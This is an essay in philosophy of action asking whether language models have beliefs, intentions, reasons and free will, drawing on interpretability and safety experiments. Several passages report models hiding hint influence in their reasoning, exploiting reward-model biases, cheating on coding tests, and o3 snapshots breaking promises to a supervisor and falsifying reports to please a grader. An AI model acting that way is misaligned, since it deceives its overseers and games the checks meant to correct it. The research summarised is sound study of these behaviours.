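The intention to use a name for someone is very different from the intention to switch off a ventilator. Goldstein and Levinstein look at what models do, and they count producing text as a kind of action because a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments in which GPT-4 played bargaining games over how to split a sum of money. It tended to ask for less when receiving an offer if it had previously been the one making offers. They find coding agents more impressive because these often write out a plan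 as a list and then follow it through many steps.

They also give reasons for caution. One is that the user sets the agent's goal. This doesn't seem decisive, because a nurse who stops a ventilator on a doctor's orders also got her goal from someone else, and she still intends to stop it. Another is that agents start each session with no memory of the last. That would matter a great deal on Bratman's account, because an agent that decides at noon to do something at six has to retain the decision until then. But the lack of memory comes from how developers set up particular products, and some assistants now keep a memory across sessions.

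The instability that threatened the case for beliefs is a more serious objection to intentions, because a model that changes course when someone rephrases a question may not have settled on anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the model may have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, but that goal could be what makes it abandon its plans. They leave the question open. Frankish is less hopeful. He chooses the theory of mind most favorable to language models and still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

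Bratman's account suggests a more direct way to test an agent. Suppose a language model in charge of the ward decides at noon to stop the ventilator at six. Researchers could ask about the plan again at three in different words, offer the man a scan at half past six, or remove the doctor from the rota. If the model kept to six o'clock, refused the scan and found another doctor, but dropped the plan on learning that the record was wrong, it would have a state that functioned as an intention. It probably wouldn't have such a state if rewording the question were enough to move the time to seven. The results could easily differ between models.

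### Measuring functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose to measure this kind of behaviour. They use "intentionality" for behaving like someone with intentions, a different sense from the philosophers' "aboutness", and they make no claims about consciousness or moral agency. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

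- **purpose**, which is keeping to a stable objective;
- **foresight**, which is anticipating consequences;
- **volition**, which is starting things without a prompt;
- **temporal commitment**, which is sticking to a plan over time and through interruptions;
- **coherence**, which is choosing steps that fit together and serve the end.

The average of the five scores determines the system's level, from 0 for averages below 1 to 4 for averages of 3.6 or more. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a program that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer with little supervision, and give it a score of about 3.0, or level 3. They argue that how much a system behaves like an intentional agent is partly a design choice, because developers can raise or lower its score by changing how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use.

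Temporal commitment and coherence are close to Bratman's standards of stability and means-end reasoning, so the test fits his account better than a test of what a system is aiming at. But averaging the scores weakens the fit, because a system with full marks on four dimensions and none for temporal commitment would score 3.2 and reach level 3, although it never stuck to a plan. Small disagreements between raters can also change a system's level. If one rater gave the contract program a point less on a single dimension, its score would fall to 2.8 and it would drop to level 2. Chiappetta and Mahari say that they have not yet validated the test, that they don't know how far human raters would agree, and that a system might behave differently while being tested.

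## Whether a language model's reasons cause what it does

Suppose researchers agreed that the language model in charge of the ward believed the man had withdrawn consent, wanted to respect his wish, and had decided to stop the ventilator at six. The model would still fail condition 3 if something else made it send the signal. Similarly, Larry wanted cream soda and went to a shop that sold it, but he went there for a haircut.

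The usual way to find out which reason a person acted on is to ask them. Researchers can ask a language model too, and they can change its internal states or beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models now write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and added hints to some, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). They compared each model's answers with and without the hint to tell whether the hint had an effect. Models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their working.

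*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. It separates the model's working, which users often don't see, from its final answer. In 55.4% of cases the model acknowledged the hint only in its working, in 0.5% only in the answer, and in 11.8% in neither. Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases. The results varied a lot between models and kinds of hint.

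So the hints affected the models' answers, and the models didn't reliably tell their users so. But this doesn't show that the models had no reasons. A student who answers (A) because a professor favours it has an ordinary reason, even if she hides it and invents a derivation. Condition 3 requires the reason to cause the act, and an agent can meet it without disclosing the reason. However, the hint may not have worked as a reason at all. Reading "(A)" once more might simply make a model more likely to write "(A)", regardless of who recommended it.

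Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second network to re-express the model's activity as millions of *features*, patterns that often go with a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to which outputs. In one problem, the model had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, and the tracing showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. When the problem involved the square root of 64, which the model could find for itself, it got 8 whatever the user suggested.

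The working in the cosine case is misleading, but the process behind it looks more like acting for a reason than a reflex does. The model started from the result it was going to reach and found a step that would lead there. A schoolchild who fudges the working to match the answer in the back of the book does the same, and does it for a reason, to get the marks. We have evidence for only part of such a reason in the model, because Lindsey and colleagues couldn't find what made it use the hint. They suspected a tendency to agree with users, but their method didn't reveal one.

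Some false explanations matter less. When the same model added 36 and 59, one part of it estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations, but learned to add in a different way. A person who just knows that 6 and 9 make 15 can't describe how her brain retrieves the answer either, and we wouldn't call that process her reason for saying "15".

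It is also hard to show that a model knows its stated reasoning is bad. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models checked their own earlier answers for clearly illogical steps, in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found one in each of the 13 answers where people had confirmed such an error, and the paper treats this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their mistakes. However, Claude also flagged 40 answers without a confirmed error, out of 69 altogether, which makes its perfect score on the 13 weaker evidence that it can recognize its errors. Even if a model does recognize an error on rereading, it may well have missed it while writing the answer.

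### People give wrong reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain what they did by drawing on common ideas about why anyone would do it, without having observed the cause. Psychologists call this *confabulation*, which differs from lying because the person believes her explanation.

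It would therefore be unfair to conclude that models have no reasons just because they misreport what influenced their answers. In one way the shoppers did worse than the models that followed a hint. A professor's opinion can be a reason for an answer, but the position of the stockings caused the shoppers' choices without being anyone's reason, since no shopper thought that stockings on the right were better made.

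The comparison only answers an unfair objection to language models, though. We have plenty of other evidence that shoppers act for reasons. Someone who comes in for milk walks to the dairy shelf, and if it is empty she tries the shop next door. The stockings case is a surprising exception to this pattern, but researchers have yet to establish that language models ordinarily act for reasons at all.

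### Planning a rhyme

The best-known attempt to do this by changing a model's internal state involves poetry. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could do this, improvisation and planning. A model improvises if it writes one word after another and looks for a rhyme when it gets to the end of the line, and it plans if it picks the rhyme first and writes a line that leads up to it.

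Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, the model wrote lines ending in "green". Making the same change at any other point in the prompt had no effect. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

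The planned word does well on the difference-making test. Removing the "rabbit" state stops the line from ending in "rabbit", and adding it, even in an unrelated poem, usually makes the line end that way. The plan also affected earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing them changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". The state settles a goal and then guides the choice of means, which is much of what Bratman thought intentions do.

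The climber's loosening grip lacked that guidance, and some other models lack it too. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran similar experiments on four small open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). When a word was added at the line break, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. The added state caused the word to appear, but the models did not write a line that led up to it.

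Jacopin had picked out features by the words they promote, without tracing them through the model, and so could have missed a plan stored in some other form. A further experiment avoided this problem by replacing *everything* the model had computed at the line break with what it computed for a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the original finding, which concerned a much larger model, but it does suggest that not every language model plans in this way.

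Size may be part of the explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that changing the rhyme features in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters changes the rhyme they end on, but the words before it don't lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word from a line written under the change and let the model finish it normally, the model went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar test to separate *forward planning*, in which an early state fixes the ending, from *backward planning*, in which that state also shapes the words that come before the ending. The Qwen models showed only forward planning.

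As with the board in the Othello-playing model, a rhyme that a probe can find may not affect what the model does. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore counts a place in the model as causally active in planning only if replacing the information there redirects the rhyme.

Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the evidence is a set of good examples more than a survey. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the cases that worked, the planned word was a difference-making state that functioned like an intention. Whether that state was part of a reason is less clear. Features for the sound of "grab it" brought up "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates, which corresponds roughly to a poet's thought that these words would rhyme, but nothing in the experiment corresponds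 to the poet's wanting a rhyme.

### A goal and a habit in the same model

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to finding a desire. During training, developers often use a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. They then trained it to write answers that fit some of these biases. Its answers began to fit other biases it had not been trained to satisfy, including the one for the extra verse.

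Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases in this model that was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tested. It was active in only one when they presented the same text without the layout of a conversation. In one example, suppressing this feature and others related to it cut the probability that the model would start an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. These features promote different acts in different settings, depending on what the model has learned that reward models rate highly. This is close to what philosophers mean when they define a desire by its role in producing action.

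The researchers had also trained the model directly to add chocolate to recipes, and the same features accounted for only a small part of that behaviour. The model seems to have written its extra verses largely because reward models rate them highly, but to have put chocolate in the soup mainly out of habit. Someone reading its answers would probably have explained both the same way.

### Changing what a model believes

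If a model wants high scores, then changing its beliefs about what earns them should change what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenAI's o3 model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used snapshots from a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. In such training, a program called the grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and the model changes in ways that raise its scores. It may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards. As long as the two coincide, its behavior won't show which it learned. Davidson's example of the man with two motives for poisoning Charles presents the same problem.

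Højmark and colleagues separated the motives by giving two copies of a snapshot opposite beliefs. They wrote thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts and trained the copies on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the copies had no model's behaviour to imitate. The researchers kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

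Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A copy of a late snapshot broke it 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot already broke most of its promises before it saw the documents, so the new beliefs mainly made it honest when honesty seemed likely to score well. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify official reports.

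The researchers used the method on trivial matters of coding style, too, such as single or double quotation marks. If *p* is the rate at which a copy uses a style when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and *q* is the rate when their preferences are swapped, the grader's pull is:

logit(*p*) − logit(*q*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

This scale has an advantage over simple subtraction, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. By the same formula, the promise-breaking rates give a pull of about 4.2 for the late snapshot and 0.7 for the early one. On coding style, the grader's pull generally grew as training went on. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

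Of these experiments, this one provides the best evidence of a state that works as a reason. In Davidson's terms, the pro attitude is towards doing what the grader rewards, and the belief is about what the grader rewards. When the researchers changed the belief, the model's choices shifted towards what it now believed would be rewarded. Extra discussion of honesty can't explain this, since both sets of documents discussed honesty and differed over who wanted it. In one example the researchers picked out, the late snapshot wrote in its working that leadership objects to deception, considered what the grader would pass, and called its own plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out.

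In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about only one party at a time. They had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then taught it that European law required a certain style of code. The model concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and it adopted the style. This made the measurement useless, so the later version sets two parties against each other. But a belief should enable an agent to do what the model did, which was to combine new information with what it already thought and act on the result.

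The evidence is limited to a single training run of one family of models, and mostly to short coding tasks. Training on the documents may have altered the copies in ways the researchers did not intend, and models that could recite the new information when asked did not always use it in more complicated tasks. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts and doesn't show what caused any particular broken promise. Since the late snapshot broke some promises even when it thought honesty would be to its advantage, it would presumably have broken a few of the others whatever it believed.

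The method has passed one outside check. Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This difference fits the impression Redwood's researchers had formed independently, that Kimi K2.5 had picked up cheating less thoroughly.

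Wanting to satisfy a grader is a poor reason for breaking a promise, but it can still be the reason the promise was broken, just as Othello's even worse reason for killing Desdemona was still his reason.

### Asking a model what it meant to say

A person who acts for a reason can usually distinguish what she meant to do from what she did unintentionally. Anscombe thought that people know this without observation. A language model might seem able to make this distinction only by rereading its output and judging whether it looks like something it would write.

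Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by writing a model's reply for it. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it normally answered that it was an accident. In another version, he also inserted the pattern of activity associated with "bread" while the model was processing the sentence. The model was then more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind.

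Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did inserting the right pattern *after* the reply. So the model's answer depends partly on its state before the word appeared, not only on rereading the conversation.

Experiments on "choice blindness" have found people making a similar mistake. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, many justified the choice by describing features of the face they had turned down. Claude usually disowned the planted word, but this doesn't show that it did better than people, because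 an unrelated word is much easier to disown than a face one nearly chose. Models don't reliably disown planted text either. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that ten models claimed to have intended an average of 25.3% of planted responses.

Lindsey's experiment is weaker evidence for condition 3 than it may seem. The word "bread" appeared because he put it there. The state he inserted affected what the model later reported about itself, but it didn't produce the word or give the model a reason for producing it. The model reported that it had meant a word that no intention of its own had produced, so its report that it meant to do something can't establish that an intention caused the act.

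A follow-up, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), examined plans that models form on their own. It found that models trained as assistants largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of a reply to an open-ended request, while models trained only to predict text do not. If somebody else starts the reply on a different topic, an assistant model becomes less certain about how to continue. Assistant models can also report that someone else has written part of their reply, but this depends on a different mechanism from the one that affects their certainty. The mechanism behind the report is active only when the model is about to judge whether someone else wrote the text. The processes that guide a model's writing are therefore partly separate from those it uses to answer questions about that writing, much as Nisbett and Wilson believed they were in people.

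### Is it fair to look inside?

Powers thinks that we know other people's reasons only through outward signs, so he concludes that it would be unfair to demand an inspection of a computer's internal states to find out whether they caused its act. He adds that we can explain only our own behaviour by referring directly to the mental states that caused it.

He is right that nobody scans the nurse before deciding why she pressed the switch. His point that a brain scan doesn't show a man's reasons also bears on language models, because researchers decide that a feature stands for "rabbit", usually by looking at the texts in which it is active, and they can be wrong. But if the label is correct, "it planned to end on 'rabbit'" explains the line by a plan, which is the kind of explanation he asked for. The evidence for this explanation is that the line changes when researchers change the plan,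 which a scan alone can't show.

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed and watched what it did, which doesn't require looking inside the model. We often learn about other people in the same way. If a colleague tells the nurse that the record is wrong and she takes her hand off the switch, we have good evidence that her belief about the man's wishes was guiding her, whatever she says afterwards. So Powers understates what we know about other people. He probably also overstates what we know about ourselves, since the shoppers who chose the right-hand stockings were wrong about their own reasons.

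We can therefore reasonably ask for evidence that a machine's reasons cause what it does, as long as we don't require its own account of them to be accurate. In some ways this evidence can be better than any we have about a person. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model stops ventilators because patients ask it to, or only because it expects inspectors to check the consent records. The hospital could train one copy to believe that inspectors check these records and another to believe that they never do, then run each copy through the same evening 300 times. Nobody could do this with the nurse, but we can take for granted that the states we are asking about in her case are beliefs and desires, which is still disputed for the model.

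## The freedom an intention is said to need

Suppose the language model in charge of the ward passed every test so far, and its own beliefs, desires and intention caused it to send the signal. Johnson would still deny that it was a moral agent, because the second step of her argument is that a moral agent's intention must arise from freedom, and the model's would not.

### John and Jack

Johnson explains what freedom contributes with a story about two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think she is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop, and see a gun at hand. John picks up the gun, aims it at her and pulls the trigger. Jack forms no intention to stop her, and he doesn't shoot. Beliefs and desires can't explain the difference, because the men share them. Johnson says John's intention explains it, and that he formed this intention freely.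 She calls the intending the "locus of freedom".

She admits that this leaves human action "somewhat mysterious", since nothing beforehand determines whether a man in this position will shoot. But she thinks morality makes sense only because human behaviour is partly non-deterministic. Nobody blames a person for sneezing, and the tradition that goes back to Descartes treats everything an animal or a machine does as equally involuntary.

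Some people reply that computers can be non-deterministic too. Neural networks, for example, learn to behave in ways that their programmers neither specified nor understand. Johnson answers that such computers may be free in some sense, but not in the way humans are. She then makes a weaker claim, that we have "no way of knowing" whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike in the way that matters for morality. All we know, she says, is that people and computers are embodied differently.

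Her argument can be set out like this:

1. Two agents with the same beliefs and desires can act differently, because one forms an intention and the other does not.
2. The agent's freedom, which is not deterministic, explains why one forms it and the other does not.
3. Only behaviour that comes from this freedom is open to moral judgment.
4. A computer is either deterministic, or non-deterministic in a way that we cannot know to be the human way.
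5. So computers do not have the intentions that morality requires, and never will.

### What the example leaves open

Johnson mentions only a few of the men's beliefs and desires. Jack may also be afraid of prison, or squeamish, or have only a mild desire for Mary to stop. Any of these would explain why he leaves the gun alone. Johnson could insist that the men are alike in every detail of their characters and brains. But nobody has met two such men, and the dispute is about whether one of them could shoot while the other did not. A determinist, who thinks that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later, would expect either both men to shoot or neither.

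A weaker version of her first premise, that beliefs and desires often leave a decision open, is surely true. They did so when the nurse chose between six o'clock and seven. But a program can settle such a choice without being free, by always taking the earlier time. Two copies of one language model also often give different answers to the same question. If acting differently on the same beliefs and desires were a sign of freedom, we would have as much reason to call these copies free as to call John and Jack free.

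Her second premise runs into an old problem about luck. If nothing in John's character, values or thinking explains why he formed the intention and Jack did not, it seems to be John's bad luck that he became a killer. In a review of *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, Jeppsson describes a case in which she decides to take up jogging and is about to put on her shoes when a random event in her brain makes her binge-watch a show on Netflix instead. The randomness gives her less control over what she does. Johnson could say that John's case is different because he meant to shoot. He did, but that doesn't explain what made forming the intention his own doing, and neither does the claim that nothing determined it.

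The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. If we can't know whether a machine's non-determinism is like ours, we can't rule out that it is. The premise therefore supports only the claim that we can't tell whether computers are moral agents, but Johnson concludes that they "can never be". The difference in embodiment would support her conclusion only if we knew that human freedom depends on having a human body, and she has just called that freedom mysterious.

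We don't know that human beings are non-deterministic in the way her argument requires. Christian List's Brains Blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of a photon hitting a half-silvered mirror. It has a 50% chance of passing through, and on the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing in the past settles whether it will. On other interpretations, hidden facts do settle it. Physicists also disagree about whether such events affect anything as large as a person. An engineer could easily connect a photon detector to the hospital program and use its output to determine whether the program stops the ventilator. The program would then have a better claim than the nurse to being physically undetermined, but it would be much less suitable to run a ward.

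Johnson might mean only that people who believe in machine freedom must prove it. That is reasonable, but it justifies her in saying only "not known to be" rather than "never".

### Acting freely without an alternative

Compatibilists reject more of the argument. They think a person can act freely, or at least responsibly, even if earlier causes determine everything the person does. The usual reason for doubting this is the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) says this principle underlies everyday excuses such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice".

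In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argues that the principle is false. He begins with a case in which Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his own decision, it excuses him. But if he acts only on his original decision, Frankfurt thinks he is fully responsible, even if he would have given in to the threat had he not already made up his mind.

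A critic could say that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changes the story. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would prefer not to reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. Black can tell which way Jones will decide because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is going to decide the wrong way, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, whichever the reader thinks would leave Jones no alternative. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

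Frankfurt's explanation is that Jones's lack of an alternative played no part in what led him to act. He proposes a new principle: people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Without the word "only", the principle would still excuse everyone in a deterministic world, if determinism means that nobody can do otherwise.

Some philosophers reply that Jones does have a tiny alternative. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains this "flicker of freedom" response: Black needs a sign, such as a facial twitch, that Jones is about to decide the other way, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign. But people don't twitch for reasons, and it is hard to believe that Jones is to blame for a murder because his face might have moved differently.

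Frankfurt remarks that a programmed machine could take Black's place, but putting a machine in Jones's place is more useful for Johnson's argument. Suppose a monitoring program watches the language model on the ward and will force it to send the shutdown signal if it is about to leave the ventilator running. The model sends the signal unprompted, and the monitor never acts. On Frankfurt's principle, the monitor's presence doesn't excuse the model. But the story doesn't show that the model is responsible, because Frankfurt assumed that Jones had reasons and acted on them. His principle would require the machine to have acted because it really wanted to, so it would need desires but no gap in the chain of causes.

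### Control through reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza have worked out in more detail what freedom might be without the power to do otherwise. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) gives the example of driving a car. He wants to turn right, turns the wheel, and guides the car round the corner. Unknown to him, the steering is broken, and the car would have gone right in the same way if he had tried to turn left. He therefore lacked what Fischer calls *regulative control*, the power to make the car go somewhere else. But he did steer it to the right, which he would not have done if a sneeze had jerked his arm. Fischer calls this *guidance control*, and thinks it is all the control that responsibility requires.

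Fischer wants a theory of this kind because he thinks our standing as agents should not "hang on a thread". Physicists might announce tomorrow that the basic laws of nature hold with a probability of 100%, or of 99%, and he doesn't think either announcement should make us stop regarding one another as responsible.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) say that an agent has guidance control of an action when it comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. They use "mechanism" to mean only the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or hypnosis. We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by keeping it the same and changing the reasons. The nurse's deliberation passes this test because she would have taken her hand off the switch if the man's daughter had told her that the record was wrong. A nurse hypnotized into pressing the switch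 might have listened to the daughter and pressed it anyway.

Fischer separates recognising reasons from reacting to them. The agent has to recognise a fair range of reasons, including some moral ones, but doesn't have to act on all of them. Otherwise nobody could be to blame for doing what they knew was wrong.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. If someone secretly stimulated a man's brain so that he responded perfectly to reasons, Fischer would not hold the man responsible. Fischer thinks people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for acting from them, which involves actually having, not just professing, certain beliefs about their own agency and its effects on the world.

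The simple hospital program lacks this freedom because it responds only to the consent field. The daughter could plead beside the ventilator without affecting the signal. A language model could take in almost anything a nurse could. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons, and that weak responsiveness is enough for people and machines alike. It points out that a model can't handle difficult conversations without keeping track of users' reasons, and asks why a system that can do this should not respond to reasons of its own.

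This argument has two problems. First, weak responsiveness, the standard in Fischer and Ravizza's first sketch, requires only that a good reason would have led the agent to act differently in at least one situation. A man who would spare his victim for exactly £1,000, but not for more or less, would meet this standard. Fischer now requires "moderate" responsiveness, partly to exclude people like this. Second, keeping track of other people's reasons doesn't show that a model has its own, because a confidence trickster follows his victims' reasons closely without sharing any of them.

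*The Specification Trap* (2025) also applies guidance control to AI. On its account, a system would have to recognise the morally relevant features of a situation, react to moral reasons, change its response when those reasons change, and keep its values coherent across contexts. But it doubts that a system would qualify if it responded only by pursuing a fixed reward. For example, whether the late snapshot of o3 kept its promises depended mainly on what it thought the grader would reward. It responded strongly to the expected reward as a reason, but apparently not to the fact that it had promised.

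On Fischer's view, that isn't quite enough to excuse the snapshot. In at least one case it described its own plan as deceptive and then carried it out. If it understood what it was writing, it recognised a moral reason and ignored it, as human wrongdoers often do. Researchers still lack evidence that a moral reason could move it when no reward was involved, or that it had the beliefs about itself that would make the mechanism its own, but they could look for both.

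### List's three conditions

Frankfurt and Fischer save responsibility by giving up the power to do otherwise. List thinks that free will without this power is too watered-down, and argues that a deterministic machine could have the power anyway. He lists three conditions, which he takes to be necessary and together sufficient for free will:

1. Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
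2. Alternative possibilities: there is more than one thing it could do.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of its actions.

A judge draws roughly this line between a planned crime, which meets all three conditions, and harm done by a sleepwalker, which does not. None of the conditions mentions consciousness or requires an agent to break the laws of nature or to have shaped its own character from the beginning.

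List's test for free will is like his test for beliefs. He asks whether our best explanation of a system's behaviour has to treat the system as an agent choosing between options. He regards passing this test as evidence of free will rather than as what free will is, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. A system that meets the first condition almost automatically meets the second. When political scientists explain a vote by the voter's preferences, they assume that the voter could have picked another party. Similarly, if we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping, and answer by citing its beliefs and desires, we treat stopping as something it could have done.

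Free choices can be predictable. List doesn't like alcohol, so his friends know he will order a drink without it, but the choice is still up to him. He also doesn't think it matters that many AI systems do nothing until somebody gives them a task, since a hibernating animal is inactive for months and is an agent when it wakes up.

List argues that we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. Optimising is therefore not enough, since talk of choosing adds nothing to our explanation of a thermostat or a chess program. We could say that a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, but we can explain it completely as a mechanical device. We could say that a chess program considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best, but we can also explain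 it as a function that assigns a next position to every position on the board, with no mention of goals or choice.

This is convincing for the thermostat but less so for the chess program. The only way to write down the program's function from positions to positions is to say that it picks the move with the highest score, and the score is what encouraged us to speak of a goal. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the score to state the rule, we may not have got rid of choice. He also allows that free will comes in degrees, so it might be fairer to say the program has a very narrow sort of choice, between chess moves and in the service of one goal.

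### A system that is deterministic and open

The remaining problem is determinism. If a computer's present state fixes its next one, it is unclear how there could be two things it could do. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, answers that determinism depends on how finely we describe a system, and proves this with a small model. An even smaller model is enough to show it. Suppose a system can start in one of two precise states, a1 or a2, where a1 always leads to b and a2 always leads to c. Now suppose we describe the system more coarsely, so that a1 and a2 both count as A, while b counts as B and c as C.

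| Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|
| a1, then b | A, then B |
| a2, then c | A, then C |

A *history* is a sequence of states that the system could go through. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some time agree for ever after. In symbols, for all possible histories *h* and *h′* and every time *t*:

if *h* and *h′* are the same up to *t*, then *h* = *h′*

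The fine description meets this condition because its two histories differ from the start, so they never agree and then separate. The coarse description does not meet it, because both histories begin with A, and then one goes to B and the other to C. List also says that something is possible at a given time if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that time. So only b is possible from a1, but both B and C are possible from A.

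In List's application, A is the state of an agent, described by the agent's beliefs, desires and surroundings. States a1 and a2 are two of the many arrangements of neurons that would realise it. If B is shooting Mary and C is leaving the gun alone, the model allows John and Jack to be in the same psychological state and do different things without violating any law of physics. Johnson's first premise could then be true without anything mysterious happening.

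A computer could also have alternatives on the coarse description, which mentions only its beliefs and goals. Computers usually generate random numbers by calculating them from a starting number called a seed. Two copies of a language model might have the same beliefs and goals but different seeds. Those beliefs and goals would leave two actions open, and the seed would determine which one each copy took. The simple hospital program has no alternatives even on the coarse description, because it sends the signal whenever the record shows that consent has gone and the rule is in force, however the voltages are arranged.

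List thinks we should use the coarse description when we ask what an agent can do. "Can" always means "can, in view of" something. People can walk but not fly, in view of human anatomy, and a traveller who can fly to Paris in view of the timetable may be unable to in view of the fare. When we say that Brutus could have spared Caesar, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the position of every particle in Rome. *No easy compatibilism* explains why this approach is attractive. Earlier compatibilists who wanted to keep the power to do otherwise had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, and many philosophers were unwilling to deny either.

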